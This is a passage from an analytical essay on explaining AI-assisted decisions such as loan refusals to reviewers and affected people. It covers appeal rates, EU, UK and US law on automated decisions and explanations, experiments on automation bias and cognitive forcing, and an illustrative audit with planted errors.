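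A fall in appeals can be good for the people affected. A hopeless appeal takes time and money, causes worry, and delays better cases. Some people may also appeal mainly to find out why the authority refused them, and a clear explanation makes that unnecessary. But a fall in appeals could also mean that explanations are reassuring people who received wrong decisions, so mistakes that an appeal would have corrected remain.

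The total number of appeals can't settle which reading is right. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. Without explanations, a third of the first group and 60% of the second appeal. Explanations then reduce appeals by a quarter, from 360 to 270. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the same fall could have any of these results:

| | Appeals against right refusals | Appeals against wrong refusals | Wrong refusals left standing | Appeals that succeed |
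|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 300 | 60 | 40 | 17% |
| Explanations help people spot errors | 190 | 80 | 20 | 30% |
| Explanations deter only hopeless appeals | 210 | 60 | 40 | 22% |
| Explanations deter everyone equally | 225 | 45 | 55 | 17% |
| Explanations mainly deter people with good cases | 240 | 30 | 70 | 11% |

The best outcome requires explanations that help people tell right decisions from wrong ones, which reviewers also need. A notice that lists the date and creditor of each missed payment might do this, because people with accurate files would recognise the entries and the loan applicant would not.

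When explanations deter everyone equally, the success rate stays at 17%, so a bank that watches only this rate would notice no change. But 15 more wrong refusals go uncorrected, and people make 75 fewer hopeless appeals. This is an improvement only if an uncorrected refusal does less than five times as much harm as a hopeless appeal, and it probably does far more than that to someone who loses a home.

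This trade-off improves as decisions become more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the same deterrence would prevent about 82 hopeless appeals and 3 good ones. So a court or bank with a very accurate system has a reasonable case for reassuring people, but it needs independent evidence of that accuracy, because people's trust in the explanation doesn't show that the system is accurate.

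None of the experiments above compared intentions to appeal after right and wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues varied how often a system erred, but did not tell participants whether it had wrongly rejected them. Esch (2025) varied whether an AI system's allocation of resources was favourable, which is different from whether it was right. An authority could cite "applicable regulations" in any refusal, right or wrong, and a description of how a court's AI works would also be the same in either case. Such explanations might well reassure people with good cases, but these studies don't show whether they do.

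### Explanations that make people object

An explanation can make a decision seem less fair. In the hiring experiment reported in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged a decision more unfair when the explanation was discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when they got no explanation. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a similar result, in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was uneven and raised it when they showed that it was equal.

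*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and Zhang, 2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 crowd workers. Some styles increased confidence in the algorithm's fairness. The styles also differed in how well they exposed problems with the whole model and with a particular case.

People respond to what an explanation reveals, and a good explanation could prompt more appeals against wrong decisions. But the institution that made the decision usually writes the explanation, and it may hide an improper reason. *Blaming Humans and Machines* notes that an employer would not openly give gender as its reason, because that would invite prosecution. The institution may also not know about an error in a person's file, and so can honestly send a reassuring explanation of a wrong decision.

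### From intentions to actual appeals

Many people who say they would appeal in a hypothetical case may never do so in a real one, which may require forms, documents, fees and months of waiting. The averages in the court study also can't be converted into a number of appeals. A fall of 0.8 points could mean that many people became slightly less inclined to appeal or that a few changed their minds completely, and even with explanations the averages remained slightly above the middle of the scale.

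Records of real appeals show that factors other than the merits of a case affect who appeals. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines appeals against algorithmic property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, for the tax years 2021 to 2024. Appeal rates and the gains from appealing both rose steeply with property value. Owners of expensive homes have more tax to save and can more easily pay for help, so a low appeal rate among poorer owners doesn't show that their assessments were right. Even so, appeals undid little of the improvement in equity that the new algorithm had brought.

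The same records show that a count of appeals to the assessor can easily miss other appeals. Owners can go straight to a separate Board of Review, which each year reduces the assessments of about 4% of properties whose owners filed no appeal with the assessor. These data cover who appeals and what they gain, not the effect of explanations.

When people file fewer appeals, those appeals can also be more effective. In *School Choice with Appeals* (2026), an experiment unrelated to AI, participants could actually file appeals against simulated school places. They filed between six and seven appeals over ten rounds under one method of allocating places and about four under another. Under the second method, participants more often had valid claims that an appeal could remedy, and their appeals were substantially more effective.

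Reversal rates also need careful interpretation. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) analyses 27 appeals on an e-commerce platform, of which 19 succeeded. This 70% success rate comes from a small test set and can't show how often such appeals succeed in general. The successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative actions, compared with 2.0 for the others. If finding an error takes that much more work, hurried reviewers will uphold wrong decisions, and the low reversal rate will look like evidence that the decisions were accurate.

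Courts are adopting AI before these questions are answered. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that the justice system of England and Wales is deploying AI faster than independent evidence is emerging about its effects on the public.

### What overseers lose when people stop appealing

Successful appeals also tell an overseer something about the decisions that nobody challenged. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show this for platforms that remove users' posts. Let F be the number of wrong decisions, R the number reversed on appeal, and ε the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. Then

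F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

This holds no matter how unrepresentative the people who appeal are, because each genuine reversal corrects one wrong decision. If few people appeal, the minimum is less informative but still correct. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure real platforms.

Suppose the bank had promised that no more than 5% of its refusals would be wrong, but 100 of its 1,000 refusals are wrong, whether or not it explains them. Without explanations, 60 refusals are reversed, which proves that the bank broke its promise as long as more than 50 of the reversals were real admissions of error. If explanations deter everyone equally from appealing, only 45 refusals, or 4.5%, are reversed, which is too few to prove it.

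Agarwal and colleagues count a reversal only if the second reviewer used the original evidence. Under that rule, the loan applicant's successful appeal would not count, because she would win it with payment records that the bank didn't have. A bank that wants to learn about mistakes in its files would have to record reversals based on new evidence separately.

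## What the law requires for reviewers and for affected people

An institution has little reason of its own to give people evidence against its decisions, so what a refused applicant receives depends largely on the law. In the European Union, two regulations matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to people whose data an organisation uses, and puts duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products, and divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system, and the "deployer", which uses it. Its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment and decisions on public benefits.

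| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to affected person | Notice of solely automated decisions, with meaningful information about their logic and consequences | On collecting the data, or normally within a month if the data came from elsewhere |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller to affected person | A copy of the person's data, and the same information about automated decisions | On request, normally within a month |
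| GDPR, Article 22 | Controller to affected person | Human intervention, a chance to comment, and a way to contest a solely automated decision | After the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Instructions for interpreting and using the output | With the system, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to deployer's reviewers | A system that they can understand, question and override | During use, from 2 December 2027 |
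| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request after the decision, formally since 2 August 2026 |

The AI Act dates apply to Annex III systems. The information given to reviewers is meant to help them prevent harm before a decision takes effect, while the information given to affected people is meant mainly to let them challenge a decision already made.

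### What reviewers are owed

Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias), particularly when the system recommends decisions. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

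The authority requirement would have helped the Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides, but the awareness requirement may achieve less. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, professionals knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality, yet were no less likely to follow it than the fair one. Training a bank's loan officers to recognise automation bias might not lower their false acceptance rate, and Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure that rate.

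These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, the AI Act's main requirement for a loan officer's competence is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the same regulation weakened. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it and need not guarantee any individual a particular level.

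### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

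In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the meaning of "decision". A lender had refused someone credit on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and wanted it to erase the data. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

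According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 applies only when there is a decision about an individual, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that a refusal of credit was significant enough, so the remaining question was whether a score is a decision. The referring German court had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract.

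The Court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender could not provide one either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

### What an explanation must contain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the firm claimed that the logic was a trade secret. What the firm had told CK did not account for the refusal. It said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that her credit standing was very good.

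An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already complied. CK went to court again. The court appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

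The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing only a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement. The Court said the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

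The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not comply. But a faithful explanation can still fail to reveal an error. The bank's notice to the loan applicant might well satisfy the Court's suggestion without alerting her to the stranger's missed payment.

Her right of access under Article 15 is more useful. It entitles her to a copy of her data and any available information about its source, and the CJEU confirmed that it must enable people to check that their data is correct. EU law therefore already lets her see the record, as Huang and Grote propose, provided she knows to ask. The opinion article *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* by Douglas (2025) argues that a right to explanation is feasible only when a model is simple enough to interpret, because post-hoc explanations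 are too unreliable to overturn an unfair decision. The warning is fair for complex models, but the loan applicant needs her file even though the bank's model is simple.

Trade secrets can limit what people see. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests at stake. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen notes that the Austrian rule generally excluding access whenever it would reveal a business secret was unlawful. This referral procedure helps affected people because an authority with the formula and other people's scores can verify an explanation that no recipient could check alone.

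### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many cases in which a person approves an AI recommendation. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill much of that gap. As published by the AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, both of which a loan applicant needs when an officer handled the case.

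The start date for Article 86 is less clear than those for Articles 13 and 14. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems, and it does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The general date of application is still 2 August 2026, as the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum also shows. Article 86 therefore formally applies already.

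Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, concluded that under the Commission's original proposal, no system would count as high-risk until Article 6 applied, so nobody would be subject to Article 86 before then. The slides are not legally binding and predate the final text, but that text has the same structure. An applicant refused credit could argue that Annex III already exists and lists credit scoring. The Commission's reading fits the wording better, because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, but only the CJEU can settle the matter.

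Many people may have to wait even longer for the right to an explanation under Article 86. Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new rules started only if the design later changes significantly. The preamble extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. Deployers are operators, so a bank that bought its scoring system in 2026 and never changed it significantly could argue that Article 86 does not apply to it even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

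Article 86 also gives people no right to human intervention or to contest the decision, only a right to an explanation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide that right. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that explanations should at least enable people to spot violations and complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. BEUC wants guidelines that require deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request. These demands are sensible, since the applicant in the loan example had no reason to suspect that she needed an explanation. But they are a campaign group's proposals, and the AI Act does not require the Commission to issue guidelines specifically on Article 86.

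### Decisions that a human formally makes

The rules on automated decisions are easiest to enforce when no human took part. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the European Data Protection Board in October 2026, describes such a case. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and permanently deactivated accounts whose reviews stayed poor. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated and unlawful, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

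The case began when a human rights group submitted complaints from 171 French drivers. The regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. The case supports the view that people have a better chance of challenging a system as a group. However, the fine does not itself compensate the drivers or establish which suspensions were mistaken.

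If Uber had required an employee to approve each suspension, Article 22 would have applied only if that approval was a formality. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A controller can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated results.

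Outsiders will find this test hard to apply, because a high rate of agreement between reviewers and the system does not prove rubber-stamping. If a system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 95% of its recommendations, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it accepts 100%. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to look at how reviewers handled the wrong recommendations, or at how much time and information they have.

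The test also concerns how reviewers work, not whether they catch errors. The loan officer had the file, could have overridden the score, and approved the refusal for reasons any lender would recognise. A court might easily call this review meaningful. The applicant would then lose the right to contest the decision under Article 22, and probably the right to an explanation of its logic. She could argue that Article 15 leaves room for explanations of other decisions because it requires them "at least" for automated ones, but her claim would be much weaker than CK's. So the officer's approval could leave her with fewer rights without making the decision more accurate.

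The SCHUFA judgment prevents this when the score comes from another company and the lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a score that the bank calculates itself. The risk of evasion is the same, but the applicant can at least ask the bank, which can explain its own formula. A court could also avoid the question by deciding that an officer who nearly always follows the score is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

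No matter who made the decision, she can still get a copy of her data under Article 15 and have errors corrected under Article 16. The bank does not have to reopen the old decision after correcting her file, but she can apply again and score 0.83. Reapplying is a real remedy if the loan is still useful to her, but it helps little if she has already lost the flat she wanted to buy.

The AI Omnibus did not change Article 22. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite the article's prohibition as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These proposed changes would make full automation easier to justify and would not help people affected by decisions that a human signs off on. Another part of the proposal would let controllers refuse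 access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts interpret this, a bank might be able to withhold an applicant's file if she wanted it to dispute a refusal.

### Britain's safeguards and the duty of inquiry

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These generally permit solely automated decisions with significant effects, but restrict them more tightly when they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires the controller to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

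The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. This helps a loan applicant, because an officer who sees little apart from a score is relying heavily on profiling. But the safeguards still do not apply if the human involvement counts as meaningful.

For public bodies, an older rule may cover some of the remaining cases. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), a dispute about school reorganisation, the House of Lords asked whether the minister had taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call this the Tameside duty of inquiry. The argument for extending it to AI is that officials have not taken those steps if they adopt a recommendation without knowing what data it used or how often such recommendations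 are wrong. Because the duty falls on the human decision-maker, having a human involved does not defeat the claim.

The Court of Appeal's 2020 decision in *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition, lends the argument some support. The court found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether the software was biased, and that the manufacturer's commercial secrecy did not excuse this failure. The equality duty is a different legal duty, but it also required a public body to investigate the tool it relied on.

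The Tameside duty would still be hard for an affected person to use. Courts leave officials considerable freedom over how much to investigate, and normally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were sufficient. The duty does not bind an ordinary private bank. It is also of little use to people who don't know AI was involved, such as the migrants whom the Home Office's IPIC tool assesses.

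### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lending law requires the same notice of a credit refusal whether a loan officer, a formula or both made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This "adverse-action notice" must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender can't simply cite its internal policies or a low score, and the official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered.

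This rule also requires explanations to be faithful, and it has the same weakness as the European one. Regulation B's sample form includes reasons such as insufficient income and delinquent credit obligations. The bank's sentence about missed payments and modest income is close to that wording, so an almost useless explanation could comply with the rule.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that bases a refusal even partly on a credit report must also name the credit bureau that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. If the stranger's missed payment was in that report, she would probably find it. But the dispute goes to the credit bureau or the company that supplied the entry, and ProPublica's figures on Experian suggest that disputes have become harder to win. Even if the report is corrected, the lender doesn't have to reconsider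 the application.

Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, comes closer to what an affected person needs. When a company profiles someone in support of a significant decision, that person may question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also say what the person could have done to get a different decision. The person can review the data used and, if they were wrong, have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. These rights apply even if the decision wasn't solely automated. But the law exempts banks and credit unions and doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants, so it would not help with most of the decisions discussed here.

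### Whether people already have a right to the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to the evidence they need to overturn a decision. They are more confident in their conclusion, where they write that the law "already grants" access, than in the heading of their legal section, where they write that individuals "may arguably" have such rights. The claim is well founded for some kinds of evidence and speculative for others.

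| Evidence | Solely automated decision | Human decision on AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| The data in the person's file | Clear right under Article 15 | Clear right under Article 15 |
| A chance to submit further evidence | Clear right under Article 22 if the basis is a contract or consent | No general right under the GDPR |
| Results for other inputs | Arguable | Weak |
| Results from equally good models | Weak | Very weak |

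The right to see the file is the strongest of these, and the one the loan applicant needs. Freiesleben and colleagues also rely on recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, which calls on controllers to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. They reasonably infer that showing people their data is the most direct way to do this. A recital can guide the interpretation of a rule but doesn't create a right by itself, so the right rests on Article 15, which creates it expressly.

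The right to submit further evidence follows from the right to express a view. An applicant with savings at another bank could tell the lender about them, and a human would have to be available to consider them. The GDPR does not specify how much weight the evidence should get.

The case for "what-if" access is weaker. Freiesleben and colleagues read the right to an explanation as covering any evidence that helps someone understand the decision, including the chance to test other inputs. The CJEU's suggestion about changes in a person's data gives this reading some support. But the Court described information that a controller might provide and didn't say that the person may choose which changes to test, which would leave that choice with the bank.

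The judgments give even less support for requiring disclosure of predictive multiplicity. The Court required an explanation of the procedure actually applied, which does not include models the bank never used and may not even have trained. Freiesleben and colleagues again cite recital 71, but its call for appropriate statistical procedures is much weaker than an individual right to see what other models would have decided.

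They also argue that standard explanation methods alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The Court's openness to counterfactual information weighs against this argument, but its account of the right's purpose supports it, because information that can't help someone contest a decision does not let them contest it "effectively". A future applicant could use this to argue that a notice such as the bank's is inadequate.

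Even a clear right to evidence does not determine who wins a challenge to a decision. Article 22 gives people a right to contest certain decisions without defining when a challenge must succeed, how quickly the controller must answer or who should review it. Freiesleben and colleagues quote earlier legal scholarship that calls this right "barely articulated", and they expect most disputes to end in negotiation with the institution rather than in court. In those negotiations, the person can usually obtain the file, but the institution still decides what it proves.

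## Designing and testing explanations for both readers

The loan officer could have questioned the file, and the applicant could legally have seen it, but neither had a reason to look. Some designs try to give the reviewer a reason by changing when the AI's advice appears or what the explanation compares it with. Designs for affected people mostly try to give them the evidence without their having to ask.

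### Deciding before the advice appears

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes an experiment in which both good and bad advice influenced doctors' diagnoses, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a person. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had no chance to form their own view first, rather than because they were deferring to a machine.

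Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think analytically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either chose first and could then revise their choice, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

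| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (f) | – | 64% | 48% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have rejected more right suggestions as well. The averages imply that h fell from about 72% to 67%, so h − f rose from about 8 points to 19. That is a real improvement, but when the AI was wrong, people who had it still did much worse than people who didn't. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

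Later tests have been less encouraging. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. When the AI's assessment was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But the first group then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers. Only 43% were right at this stage, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be chance. Few people adopted the AI's answer outright, and most of those who were wrong chose "medium". A larger experiment with 260 people also found no benefit for assisted decisions.

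So the first judgement was often better than the one that replaced it. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a third party resolve disagreements between the person and the AI. A bank could do this by storing both judgements and sending the case to another officer whenever the first officer changed their view. An applicant who appealed would also benefit from knowing that the officer had initially wanted to lend.

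Committing to an answer can also lead people to stick with a mistake. In a small analysis of 27 participants who answered before seeing an AI's answer, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

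Forcing designs may also help some reviewers more than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The designs failed particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found larger average benefits for people who enjoy such thinking.

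Withholding part of the explanation is another way to make people think. In two studies with 264 and 210 participants, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. The tasks were finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar. A full explanation probably makes the answers to such tasks easy to check, as in the maze experiments.

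A designer can also have the AI give information without recommending an action. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. A biased AI that recommended an action made them call the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

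None of this would have got the applicant her loan. An officer who decided before seeing the AI's recommendation would have read the same file, seen two missed payments and probably refused her, and the recommendation would then have confirmed that decision.

### Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human choice

Most explanations list reasons for the AI's choice, but a contrastive explanation gives reasons for that choice over a particular alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used the alternative that a person would probably have chosen, which they predicted with a model trained on other people's answers.

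The 628 participants chose exercises for fictional people. For example, the AI suggested Pilates for Natalie, a 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for her flexibility. Participants completed five tasks alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The AI was right in 10 of the 14.

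| Help received | Accuracy with this help | Wrong suggestions followed (f) | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 54% | 54% | 41% |
| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's suggestion with the choice a person would likely make improved people's skill more than ordinary explanations did, but they did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. One likely cause is that when the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too, so people were comparing two bad options. Having people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion did not reduce this reliance either. The researchers suggest this is because an explanation that addresses a person's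 own choice is especially persuasive. People who decided first also felt less competent and less free to choose.

The gain in skill could still be useful if it helped officers spot bad recommendations later. But the experiment measured the gain only minutes after the lesson, and the task was choosing exercises, which has facts to learn. Buçinca and colleagues doubt that hiring, for example, has as many such facts.

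In lending, a contrast might expose a refusal based on a postal district, because most officers would have lent to that person. It would reveal nothing about the stranger's missed payment, because most officers who saw that file would also have refused the loan.

### Notices, records of checks and fresh reviews

For the applicant, a better notice would list each piece of data, where it came from and what the officer did to verify it:

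- Income of 32,000 euros, from your application. The officer compared it with two payslips.
- Missed payment in March on a phone contract, reported by the phone company. The officer did not verify it.
- Missed payment in June on a car loan, reported by a credit bureau that matched it to you by name. The officer did not verify the match.

This form shows the applicant which entry to dispute, and it might also make the officer hesitate before writing "did not verify" twice. If the form has only boxes to tick, officers will probably learn to tick them without checking, so it should have a space for naming the document they consulted.

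If she appeals, the new reviewer should read her evidence and the file before seeing the score or the officer's reasons. The EDPS briefing distinguishes sequential review, where a second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from parallel review, where two people judge independently. If two independent reviewers each miss half of the errors, only a quarter will get past both. But if both have only the same wrong file, they may make the same mistake, so the new reviewer also needs new evidence. After reaching a view, the reviewer should read and answer the original reasons, which may include something the applicant left out.

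*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) combines ideas like these from the research literature into a framework with five features: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinise the system. One possible safeguard is a second automated system, run by another organisation, which flags any decision that differs from its own. The framework also includes six practices for developers, such as debating modelling choices with critics, checking quality after deployment and accepting outside oversight.

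Alfrink and colleagues offer the framework as a starting point for tests. Researchers have tested some of its elements separately, but often without measuring how many errors they expose. Experiments on explanations and on the right to human review have mostly measured reviewers' accuracy or people's sense of fairness. Evidence on interactive control includes Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, and evidence on tools for scrutiny comes mainly from Stewart's legal cases.

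*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how contestable a system is. The system's developers or users rate eight properties in a questionnaire, and the score is a weighted sum. Explainability has a weight of 0.30. Openness to contestation, traceability and safeguards have weights of 0.12 each, adaptivity and auditing 0.10 each, and ease of contestation and explanation quality 0.07 each.

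In the paper's main example, a hospital system for reading chest X-rays scores 0.551 even though it gives patients no way to challenge a result. Under these weights, a system that nobody could contest might still score up to 0.59 for explainability, traceability, auditing and explanation quality. The questionnaire is a useful list of questions, but its total can hide whether patients can challenge a result, which is the answer that matters most to them. The paper's formal definition of contestability includes how often challenges succeed for the least successful group, but the score leaves this out.

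### An audit with planted errors

A bank can measure what its explanations achieve by planting errors among the cases its officers review. It starts with test files whose facts it has verified independently, alters some of them, for instance by adding a stranger's debt, and runs its system on the altered files. Each change must turn a correct recommendation into a wrong one. Adding a missed payment to the file of someone the bank would have refused anyway doesn't do this, because the refusal would still be correct.

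Suppose the bank prepares 200 refusals, 160 right and 40 wrong. It randomly assigns officers to see each case without an explanation, with the usual short sentence, or with an itemised notice like the one above. No officer sees the same case twice, and the software stops test decisions from taking effect.

The bank then gives the same cases to people in the applicant's position. Participants study a folder of the applicant's payslips, contracts and bank statements, then read the notice. This is easier than giving volunteers altered copies of their own files, because each volunteer could judge only one version. An error counts as found only if the participant rejects the refusal and identifies what is wrong. The numbers in both tables below are invented.

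| Planted error | Cases | Officers, no explanation | Officers, short sentence | Officers, itemised notice | Affected people, short sentence | Affected people, itemised notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else's debt | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Misapplied rule | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Miscalculated score | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total found | 40 | 16 | 12 | 18 | 5 | 22 |

The two groups find mostly different errors. If six of the errors they find with the itemised notice are the same, together they find 34 of the 40. If they find one error in common with the short sentence, together they find 16, no more than the officers find alone without any explanation. The bank should also count how many correct refusals the affected people challenge, because a notice that made everyone object would be of little use.

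For the officers, assume that everyone who rejected a wrong refusal also identified the error. Their results are then as follows.

| | No explanation | Short sentence | Itemised notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refusals accepted, out of 160 | 128 | 144 | 136 |
| Wrong refusals accepted, out of 40 | 24 | 28 | 22 |
| h | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| f | 60% | 70% | 55% |
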